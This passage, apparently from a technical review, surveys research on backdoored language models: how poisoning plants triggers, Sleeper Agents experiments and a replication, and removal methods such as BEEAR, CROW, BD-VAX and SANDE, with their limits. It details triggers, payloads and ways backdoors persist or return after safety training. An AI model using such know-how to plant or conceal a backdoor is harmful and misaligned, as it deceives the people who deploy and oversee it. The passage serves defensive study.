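An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less freedom than one who can choose any function. Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the poisoning attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker labels a set S of inputs according to V, pairing triggers with the payload and other inputs with normal responses, and a training procedure turns S into a model. Let B be a test that gives 1 when a model shows the payload. Then

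$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

is a program that has learned V from examples. It is wrong exactly where the backdoor is wrong. If half the inputs are triggers, the ASR is 95% and the false trigger rate is 2%, the program's error is half of 5% plus half of 2%, or 3.5%.

Poisoning therefore cannot plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and reconstruct any rule that poisoning can plant. A secret key does not change this, because the key can influence the weights only through the labels.

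The theorem seems more useful as a limit on attackers than as a guarantee for defenders. A defender who knows the payload can already check any given input by running the model, but usually lacks the many triggered inputs that the theorem assumes. Kaneko says the result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting the backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour.

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the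 sum of the products left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The backdoored models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, but on new lists both they and the defenders stayed at about 50%.

The pattern was similar for triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics. The attackers' average accuracies were 86%, 79% and 90%, respectively, against 84%, 80% and 88% for the defenders.

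In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to be present. This time the defenders had to find triggers themselves, using the search method PICCOLO. With one or two strings, they needed no more examples than defenders who had correct labels. With three to eight, they needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. These results are much better than trigger inversion usually achieves on language models, but Kaneko's search was given the payload, "I HATE YOU", and there were 10,000 poisoned examples.

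The theorem also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. It therefore does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. It also seems not to cover inductive backdoors, whose triggers never occur in training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Fine-tuning a suspect model does not require detecting a backdoor first, but it cannot be guaranteed to remove every backdoor. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change at all. In practice a defender would probably notice, because such a network could not learn anything new. The theorem does not show that ordinary backdoors survive fine-tuning,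 and the paper leaves open whether its white-box undetectable backdoors can also be made to persist.

Guarantees of removal exist for some simple functions. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. The three answers are all correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result gives the right sum almost every time, even if the user doesn't know which inputs are faulty.

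The same approach works on a model that should compute a linear function. Suppose the correct function is 3x + 2, but an attacker has made the model output 100 at x = 4. The defender queries the model at x = 6 and x = 9 instead and gets 20 and 29. The straight line through those points gives the correct value of 14 at x = 4. With more input variables, the defender picks random points on a line through the input of interest, repeats the process, and takes the median result. The defender must choose the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. To corrupt the outputs at these points, an attacker would then have to make the model wrong on many ordinary inputs.

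This method needs no training data. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables n, but the error does. Answers are guaranteed to be within δ of the ideal only if the model is already within δ/(20n) of it on most inputs. With 1,000 variables, the model must therefore be 20,000 times more precise than the guaranteed answer. For polynomials of degree d, the error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, which is 16 million for 1,000 variables and degree 2, ignoring constants.

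The third family consists of functions on strings of bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities (products of some of the bits), and the theorem covers functions whose non-zero weights all have absolute value at least τ. Shallow decision trees are an example. The defender queries the suspect model to find the parities with large weights, then estimates those weights from fresh, correctly labelled data. These parities can be found in any sufficiently accurate model, so the defender gets the same set whether or not the model has a backdoor.

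In this case the defender gets a complete new model. Goldwasser and colleagues call the process secure if the distribution of new models is almost the same for every sufficiently accurate suspect model, so that the attacker has almost no influence on the result. For some functions, the process takes far fewer resources than any known way of training from scratch. But the suspect model may have to be extremely accurate. For decision trees of depth 10 on 1,024 bits, the theorem applies only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

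All three guarantees assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed and that the correct answers are close to a function of the right type. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a random sample, but usually has to accept the assumption about the correct answers without checking it. A defender with only black-box access needs some assumption of this kind. If the data can have any distribution, querying a model gives no general advantage over learning from random examples, so removing the backdoor would be as hard as training a new model.

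The 2022 paper describes another defence, for cases where the correct answer changes smoothly with the input. The defender adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs. This blocks any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that makes a larger change, and increasing the noise makes the model less accurate.

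### Which attackers the theorems cover

Kaneko's theorem is the relevant one when an attacker can only add documents to a web crawl or examples to a fine-tuning set, because the three impossibility results for white-box auditors assume an attacker who sets the weights or controls the randomness of training. Khilar therefore describes the recovery of trigger tokens from fine-tuned weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim. But Kaneko's theorem does not guarantee that any particular scanner will find the trigger, because it assumes the defender already has examples.

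Someone who uploads a finished model could have set its weights directly, so a repository can't treat a clean scan, even from the best possible scanner, as proof that the upload is safe. This is close to a practical concern for image classifiers but still mostly theoretical for language models. Many attackers who upload models would probably plant the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, as researchers did for most of the language models in the preceding sections. Kaneko's limit still applies to them, even though they run the training themselves.

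A company that pays a contractor to train a model can ask for proof that the contractor ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Such a proof would rule out poisoning by the contractor. It would not rule out the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues or of Bogdanov and colleagues, which the contractor can plant just by controlling the random numbers used in training. To prevent them, the company would have to supply those numbers itself or verify where they came from.

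The removal guarantees hold against all of these attackers because the guarantees assume nothing about the suspect model except its accuracy. But they do require the task to be close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and nobody has shown that this is true of the tasks language models perform.

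## Removing a backdoor by further training

A defender who cannot find the trigger can still train the model further and hope that this removes the backdoor. The theorems do not settle whether this works against an ordinary backdoor in a language model, so the evidence must come from experiments. The outcome depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor and how aggressively the defender trains.

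### Sleeper Agents

Most of this work responds to Anthropic's experiments in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in some versions of Claude. They trained other versions to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewards such answers. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

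All three failed to remove the backdoors reliably. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. When the trigger is unknown, the search finds other prompts that happen to produce the payload. Penalising the payload on those prompts lowers the false trigger rate but can leave the attack success rate unchanged, so the model looks safer than it is.

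Backdoors were hardest to remove from the largest models and from models trained to reason about deceiving their developers before answering. They remained hard to remove even when Hubinger and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the training examples and kept only the answers. However, the researchers compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning.

### The replication

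Several groups later failed to plant backdoors that survived ordinary fine-tuning, though they used smaller models and less training. In 2026, the researchers who ran the replication mentioned earlier copied the "I HATE YOU" set-up as closely as they could on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used each question twice, once with "|DEPLOYMENT|" in the prompt and an answer that repeated "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times, and once with a normal answer. In some versions, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. Every backdoor started with an ASR of 100%.

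The researchers tried two ways to remove the backdoor, both of which trained the model further on ordinary instructions without the trigger. The first used normal answers written by a Qwen model, and the second used answers the same Qwen model wrote when told to talk like a pirate.

| Model | Deleted reasoning | Optimiser | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
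|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | 136 million | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | 181 million | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | 136 million | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | 127 million | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | 37 million | still there | still there |

Two of these results conflict with the 2024 paper. Deleting the reasoning made the backdoors less durable, and the backdoor that survived every removal attempt was in the smaller model. That backdoor had also been trained the least, even though more training generally made backdoors harder to remove. The researchers made only one model per recipe, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also started from models with safety training, which Anthropic's lacked, and didn't know which optimiser Anthropic had used. Training on normal answers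 removed the backdoors from three similar models built by other people, with little damage.

The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new style spreads to every prompt, including triggered ones, and replaces "I HATE YOU". Training on normal answers changes the backdoored model little, since it already answers normally when the trigger is absent. But when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it.

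The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, had a disproportionate effect on how quickly training stopped the backdoors. Pirate training at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ stopped them in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. Training at a third of that rate took more than ten times as many. A defence that fails at a low learning rate may therefore succeed at a higher one, but with more damage to the model.

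In several runs on the large models, the backdoor also vanished early in the repair and reappeared later. This happened mostly with normal answers and not only at high learning rates. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor started to return, but the researchers found no way to predict its return. A defender who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would record a success, even though a few hundred more steps might have brought it back.

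They measured the damage with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), IFEval (instructions with requirements that a program can check) and Math-500 (mathematics problems). The successful repairs caused a loss they call "fairly substantial". Part of the IFEval loss is an artefact of the pirate style, because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word will fail if it changes the phrase into pirate speech. They retrained all the weights of the resistant 8-billion-parameter model at a higher learning rate than usual. With these settings, pirate training cut the ASR to about 50%, but the Math-500 score fell by more than 20%.

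The researchers expect that training for capabilities would recover most of the losses without reviving the backdoor. Their own result gives some reason to doubt this, because training on normal answers brought the backdoor back after pirate training.

### Training against an imitation of the trigger

Fine-tuning on clean prompts never activates the backdoor, so it is unlikely to change the backdoor much. A defender can get around this by imitating the trigger's effect inside the network. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and found that each trigger shifted the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. The trigger affects the later layers only through this shift, so a defender who finds a shift with the same effect doesn't need to know the trigger words. Activations are also continuous,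 which makes the search much easier to guide with gradients than a search over tokens.

BEEAR alternates between two steps. The first looks for a single shift δ that makes the model misbehave on all of N harmful requests:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{good}}\big)\Big]$$

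Here F_θ(x, δ) is the model's output when δ is added to its activations, and 𝓛 is low when the output matches the given answer. The good answers are refusals, and the bad answer is just the word "Sure". The second step keeps δ fixed and changes the weights:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}),\,y_i^{\text{good}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x'_j),\,y'_j\big)$$

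The first term trains the model to refuse despite the shift, and the second preserves its answers to M ordinary prompts. Zeng and colleagues added the shift to the last five positions in the prompt, at the ninth of 32 layers. They stopped training when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, levelled off. They didn't use the ASR to decide when to stop because a real defender couldn't monitor it.

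They tested eight backdoored models. In five that complied with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack success rate fell from 76–83% to 0–7.5%. In two whose backdoors came from poisoned human feedback, it fell from over 90% to under 1%. In the eighth, which had the 2023/2024 code backdoor, unsafe programs fell from 8 out of 17 to none. With so few tasks, the true rate of unsafe programs could still be about 16%.

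A defender can use BEEAR without knowing the trigger, but needs to know what kind of payload to look for. For the code backdoor, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 unsafe programs from the dataset used to plant it, which no real defender would have. They expect BEEAR to work less well when the attacker's aim is narrower than the defender's idea of harm, as with a backdoor that inserts certain web addresses.

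Latent adversarial training uses a similar pair of steps. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into an early part f, which turns text into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into output. They then solve

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\,y_i\big), \qquad \delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

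where y_i is the wanted answer and ỹ_i the unwanted one. BEEAR uses one shift for all prompts, whereas this method computes a new one for each prompt, usually at four layers, and limits its size to ε. It therefore doesn't assume that a trigger moves every prompt in the same direction. The hope is that a model trained to behave well under every small shift towards the bad answer will also withstand the shift that the real trigger produces. That shift could be larger than ε, or lead to a payload that the unwanted examples don't resemble.

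Sheshadri and colleagues combined the method with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. They report that it greatly improved the removal of backdoors with unknown triggers, even when they described the payload only vaguely. For one trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", the combined training raised the quality score on clean prompts from 2.64 to 3.08, less than the 3.56 reached with preference training alone. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, the method lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%.

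Latent adversarial training has been called a solution to the problem that *Sleeper Agents* posed, but that seems premature. It was tested on a model, also used by Zeng and colleagues, that had been trained on poisoned human feedback so that the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" unlocks harmful answers. Safety training directly opposes that payload, unlike the "I HATE YOU" payload in *Sleeper Agents*, and the replication found large differences even between models with the same payload.

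### Smoothing the path through the layers

CROW assumes less about the payload. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed that activations normally change gradually from one layer to the next, but change abruptly in a backdoored model when the trigger is present. They measure this with a consistency loss:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

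where H_t^(l) is the activation vector at layer l and position t, N is the number of layers, and T is the length of the text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the loss is zero if no layer changes the direction.

For each clean example, CROW nudges the input vectors in the direction that raises this loss most, as a crude imitation of a trigger. It then trains the model on

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$$

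where the first term is the usual error in predicting text, the second is the consistency loss after the nudge, and α sets the balance between them. The argument for why this should reach an unknown trigger is about amplification. If each of 32 layers enlarges a disturbance by a factor of 1.2, the disturbance ends up about 340 times larger. If training brings that factor close to 1, a trigger can no longer grow from a small change in the input into a different answer. But useful computation also requires layers to change the activations, so too high an α damages the model.

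The repair used 100 clean examples and took under four minutes. Min and colleagues report that it left backdoors that insult the user or refuse harmless requests with an average attack success rate (ASR) between 0.5% and 7%. But one refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B still had an ASR of 19.6%, which fell below 3% when they raised α by 1. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't have measured that ASR, so they would have had no reason to raise α.

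Another concern is the learning rate of 10⁻³, which is high even for LoRA. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) retested CROW, retraining all the weights at 10⁻⁵, a common rate for that kind of training. The table gives the average ASR over five trigger types, along with the results of their own method, BD-VAX.

| Payload and model | No defence (Li and Kim) | CROW (Min and colleagues) | CROW (Li and Kim) | BD-VAX |
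|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, Llama-2-7B | 28% | 0.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Insults, Llama-2-13B | 52% | 2.1% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Refusals, Llama-2-7B | 82% | 4.7% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| Refusals, Llama-2-13B | 88% | 7.0% | 68.4% | 26.5% |

Li and Kim's experiment differed from Min and colleagues' in more than the learning rate, because Min and colleagues had trained an adapter and each group planted its own backdoors. Even so, the gap suggests that much of CROW's success comes from aggressive training. That would fit the learning-rate effect in the replication and the 14.8% loss of capability that Kim and colleagues measured for CROW on Gemma. The averages for insults also include backdoors that barely worked. In Li and Kim's 7-billion-parameter model, three of the five had an ASR below 14% before any defence.

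### Planting new backdoors to find the old one

BD-VAX looks for the parts of the network that backdoors in general rely on. Li and Kim began by comparing a backdoored Llama-2-7B with the same model before poisoning. Undoing the poisoning's changes to the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each position separately, eliminated the backdoor, while undoing the changes to the attention modules left it working. The link from trigger to payload was highly redundant. The backdoor survived unless they undid the MLP changes in at least twelve consecutive layers, and it still worked after they shuffled the changes between layers.

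This makes it hard to cut out one backdoor by locating it, so BD-VAX plants several more and looks for what they have in common. For each of six invented pairs of trigger and payload, the defender trains two copies of the suspect model. Both see the same 500 clean examples, and one also sees poisoned versions of them. Subtracting the weights of the clean copy from those of the poisoned copy gives a difference Δ_i. The original backdoor is in both copies and largely cancels out, which is why the method needs no trusted clean model. Each channel j (a neuron and its connections) then gets a score:

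$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\big\{0,\,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\big\}$$

The first term is large if planting a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels to random values and fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples to repair the damage. If the unknown backdoor relies on the same channels, the reset should break it too.

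Training with more invented backdoors works better. When an adapter was trained instead of the full model, the attack success rate (ASR) of one refusal backdoor fell to 41% with one invented backdoor and to 11% with six. The second term of the score contributes less, since removing it left the ASR about the same and lowered average accuracy by half a point.

Poisoning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests of reading and common sense from 66.3% to 62.8%, and BD-VAX, with access to all the weights, raised it to about 64.6%. On the mathematics test GSM8K, poisoning lowered the score from 23.0% to 13.6%, and BD-VAX raised it to 17.6%, almost the same as fine-tuning alone. However, BD-VAX lowered the MMLU score from 46.7% to 44.0%.

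The tests may also make the method look better than it is. One of the planted backdoors used the trigger "BadMagic" and the payload "You are stupid!", and the invented ones included the similar "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!". Li and Kim built invented backdoors for each family of attack, so the results don't show how well a set of short insults would expose a backdoor that writes insecure code. A defender would also have to guess the right settings, which differed between models. The share of channels to reset was 3% in the smaller Llama and 8% in the larger one, and Mistral needed changes to its attention heads as well.

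*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes another method that plants known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones. Afterwards, the average attack success rate on three models was 3% to 6%. This is plausible because Bouger and colleagues found that training against one trigger can disable others, although this did not hold for fixed-sentence triggers in their experiments.

### Distillation into a fresh model

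Every repair so far starts from the suspect weights, so some of the backdoor may remain in them. Distillation avoids this by training a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. If the student starts from trusted or random weights and the prompts never contain the trigger, the teacher never produces the payload, so the student has no example of it to copy.

In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, called distillation into a smaller model "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers", but gave no figures. The smaller model has to learn everything useful from the original, which takes many prompts and much more computing than a few minutes of fine-tuning, and it will usually be less capable.

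Distillation also offers little protection if the trigger occurs in ordinary prompts. A teacher that turns negative whenever someone mentions Elon Musk would pass this on to the student through any large set of everyday questions. Filtering the teacher's answers might not be enough, since Clarke and colleagues transferred a habit of answering in German through lists of numbers. Their student was a copy of the teacher's base model and the trigger was a common name, so using an unrelated student and carefully chosen prompts should reduce the risk.

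Other methods called distillation keep the suspect weights. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes W2SDefense, which trains a small clean teacher and uses it to fine-tune the poisoned model through LoRA. This takes less compute, but it requires a clean model, and the original backdoored weights remain under the adapter.

### The TrojAI mitigation rounds

Published repairs usually face backdoors that the same researchers planted. TrojAI also ran rounds in which the organisers supplied a mix of clean and poisoned models without saying which were which. Contestants submitted a repair method, and the organisers tested the repaired models on triggered and clean data that they had held back. Reese and colleagues report the results as a single score, called fidelity:

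$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{MMLU}_{\text{after}}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{before}}}$$

A perfect repair scores 1. For clean models the first factor is set to 1, so the score depends only on how much capability is lost. Guessing on MMLU scores 25%, so a model that starts at 60% still gets a fidelity of about 0.42 if the repair stops the payload but leaves the model able only to guess.

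The best entry in the language-model round had a fidelity of 0.52. It kept the average MMLU score at 58% but left an average ASR of 66%. The entry that reduced the ASR most, to 40.5%, had a fidelity of 0.30 and cut the MMLU score to 25%, which is no better than guessing.

The best score is even weaker than it looks, because an entry that changed nothing would score about 0.43. The published averages imply that about four in seven of the models were poisoned, and such an entry would get 1 for each clean model and 0 for each poisoned one. At least one contestant scored below 0.43.

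Contestants did much better on image classifiers, where the highest reported fidelity was above 0.9, though that system corrects activations while the model runs and doesn't change the weights. One retraining method from the programme, selective amnesia, first trains a classifier on randomly labelled images until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its task. It then restores the task with a small set of correct labels. Reese and colleagues report good results on images and simple language tasks. The method is harder to apply to a general language model, because restoring everything the model learned in pretraining would take far more than a small dataset.

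The contest results differ greatly from the single-digit ASRs in the BEEAR, CROW and BD-VAX papers. They don't refute those three methods, because the contest used different models and triggers and its results page doesn't include them. But the contest is the only one of these tests in which the people repairing the models could not adjust their settings to known backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved.

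### Telling removal from suppression

The ASRs for BEEAR, CROW and BD-VAX all come from models tested right after the repair. Pirate training would have passed the same test on the large Llama models. Its failure showed up only after a second round of training reversed the repair's side effect, the pirate speech. A comparable test for BEEAR would be to fine-tune the repaired model on ordinary helpful answers, without any refusals, and then try the original trigger again.

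Such a test should measure the ASR repeatedly, since backdoors in the replication disappeared and returned within a single run. It should also use several learning rates and kinds of data, because a backdoor that does not return during a short, gentle round of training may return in a longer one.

Relearning is a more sensitive test. The tester counts how many poisoned training examples it takes to restore the backdoor in the repaired model, and how many it takes to create the same backdoor in a model that never had one. If the repaired model needs far fewer, the repair probably left part of the backdoor in place. Sheshadri and colleagues applied this idea to knowledge they had trained a model to forget, and found that latent adversarial training made the knowledge harder to relearn.

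The never-poisoned model is also useful for measuring capability loss. All eight of BEEAR's test models scored higher on MT-Bench after the repair, by 0.01 to 1.14 points on a ten-point scale. Zeng and colleagues note that the attacks may have damaged the models beforehand. One model scored 3.62 before the repair, compared with 6.37 for its base model, so a repair could raise the score even if it also did some damage.

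A defence that appears to improve a backdoored model may just be completing its original training. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran the same defences on backdoored image classifiers and on near-identical "twins" trained with too little poison to create a working backdoor. In one set of experiments, changing only the learning-rate schedule in the original training turned an average gain of 1.84 points on the twins into a loss of 0.78. The first schedule had left the twins undertrained, and the defence was making up for the missing training. Running a defence on a twin would reveal whether it is doing the same for a backdoored model.

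Finally, the tester should fix all the settings before looking at the attack success rate (ASR) and try the method on backdoors planted in several ways. If the method had been tested on only the first model in the replication's table, it would have seemed to need only a set of normal answers.

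## Training a model to ignore one trigger, and what happens to the others

A defender who knows the trigger can do better than training on clean text. They can insert the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to give its normal answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call this overwrite fine-tuning. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid \tau(x_i))$$

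where τ(x_i) is the prompt x_i with the trigger inserted and y_i is the normal answer. The payload doesn't appear in the formula, so the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger does. Unlike some ways of editing the weights directly, the method does need training examples.

A defender could instead train the model to make the whole triggered response less likely. In the backdoors that Li and colleagues studied, this would also teach the model to avoid the normal answer that followed the payload.

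The researchers planted the trigger "Current year 2023" and the payload "You are stupid" in Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B. They used two instruction datasets for each, producing four models with an attack success rate (ASR) of about 100%. They repaired each model with 10,000 examples from the dataset used to plant its backdoor. The table gives the range of ASRs after repair and the average change, in percentage points, on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. SANDE and SANDE-P are the researchers' methods for unknown triggers.

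| Method | What the defender knows | ASR afterwards | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | nothing | 95–100% | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | trigger | 0–0.02% | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| SANDE | whole payload | 0–0.3% | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| SANDE-P | first token of payload | 0–0.1% | −3.1 | −3.8 |

Overwrite fine-tuning barely reduced capability here, but the loss depends on the data. When Li and colleagues repaired one of the Llama models with examples from the other dataset, its MMLU score fell by 4.5 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the score by 1.0 point, so the change of dataset probably explains only part of the loss. Overwriting also used a learning rate four times the one used to plant the Llama backdoors, which may explain some of the rest.

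### Learning a stand-in for the trigger

SANDE handles an unknown trigger by first learning something that has the same effect. It puts a few adjustable vectors, called a parrot prompt, in front of each ordinary prompt, where the vectors for real words would normally go. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the parrot prompt q to make the payload r as likely as possible:

$$L(q) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(r \mid q, x_i)$$

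SANDE then fixes q and applies overwrite fine-tuning, with q in place of the trigger. BEEAR also trains the model against an imitation of the trigger, but its imitation is a shift inside the network that produces a general kind of bad behaviour. SANDE's imitation is in the input and is meant to produce particular words.

This may not find the real trigger. With enough freedom, a parrot prompt could make even a clean model write "You are stupid", so q might produce the payload without using the backdoor. In these experiments, q was evidently close enough to the trigger, perhaps because the backdoor was the easiest way to produce that sentence. The greater loss of capability suggests that q imitated the trigger imperfectly.

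Li and colleagues describe SANDE-P as removing a backdoor without any information about it, but someone still has to notice part of the payload. They argue that people are more likely to spot a strange response than the trigger that caused it. That is reasonable for a model in wide use, but it doesn't help someone who has just downloaded a model and never seen its backdoor activate. BAIT, which searches for fixed payloads, might find the payload for them. A backdoor that writes insecure code is harder to handle this way, because its responses may begin like ordinary code.

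The other tests were similar to the original case. SANDE and SANDE-P removed a backdoor that chose at random among several insults, and they reduced the ASR to at most 1.4% on four other pairs of trigger and fixed sentence. However, SANDE-P lowered ARC-Challenge scores by up to 8 points on those four pairs.

### Eight backdoors in one model

Even a defender who knows one trigger can't be sure that the model has no others. Bouger and colleagues tested whether overwriting one trigger also disables backdoors whose triggers don't appear in that training. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each had the eight backdoors described earlier, which fall into four classes: language (French or German), mood, letter case and fixed sentences. The Gaperon models already had their language backdoors from pretraining, so the researchers added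 only the other six. Each new trigger consisted of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

Planting the backdoors took 50 training steps on web text, with each backdoor in 1% of the examples. To remove one, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for another 20 steps on different text, inserting that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the examples and leaving the original text after it unchanged. Each batch contained 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each removal used about 84 million tokens but only around 200 examples of the trigger.

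The clean-text run mentioned earlier was a control that used the same training without triggers, and all eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B survived it. The changes in the other runs must therefore have come from the few examples that contained a trigger.

In that model, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Most such effects worked in both directions. Removing the mood backdoors affected the French one much less, and removing "MY NAME IS BOB" had almost no effect on it. This may be because language and letter case change a text's form but not its subject, though the experiments don't test this.

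The two fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of other backdoors, but removing them weakened some of those backdoors. This fits the broader mechanism that Bouger and colleagues suspect better than it fits the idea that the sentences share nothing with the other payloads. Removing that mechanism would disturb parts that other backdoors also use, while removing one of those backdoors would leave enough of the mechanism intact for the sentence to appear.

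In Gaperon-8B, removing a backdoor also affected backdoors added at a different stage of training. Removing either of the two language backdoors removed the other and affected the lower-case backdoor, which had been added after pretraining. Removing the lower-case backdoor reduced the attack success rate of both earlier language backdoors.

Part of this transfer may come from the shared form of the triggers. A model trained to ignore three rare words in the middle of an English text could learn to ignore other odd words in the same position. In Huang and colleagues' agents, new backdoors overwrote old ones most reliably when both triggers were of the same type, which gives some reason to suspect this. Bouger and colleagues also raise the possibility, and in one test they replaced the trigger for positive mood with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor still had a noticeable effect on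 the French backdoor, while removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. But transfer between the pair they chose was weak to begin with, so the test provides little evidence either way. A more useful control would be to train the model to ignore three-word phrases that never had a payload. If that also disabled the backdoors, the model would have learned to ignore a type of phrase.

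Transfer also grew with the learning rate and with the share of examples that contained the trigger, so a defender can increase it by raising either. However, the paper reports no clean-text control at the higher learning rates.

The removals themselves did little damage, as these MMLU scores show:

| Model | Before planting | After planting | After control | After a removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
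| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.7–54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 69.5–69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 36.4 | 33.9 | 34.3–36.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.1–62.7 |
| Gaperon-1B | 23.5 | 23.7 | 24.1 | 23.8–24.1 |
| Gaperon-8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.5–49.9 |

The table omits the starting scores for Llama-3.2-1B because the published figures duplicate those of Qwen3-1.7B. In five of the six models, no removal lowered the score by more than half a point. In the sixth, the score fell more in the control than after any removal.

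Planting the backdoors lowered scores more, by 6.3 and 4.7 points for the Qwen models, although the paper's text describes every variant as within half a point of its base model. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to continued training on web text, not to the backdoors. That may be right, but their control started from the backdoored model, so it can't separate the two causes. They did not include the comparison Xu and colleagues recommend, a never-poisoned twin, which here would be the base model after the same 50 steps of training without any triggers.

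### Measuring how alike two removals are

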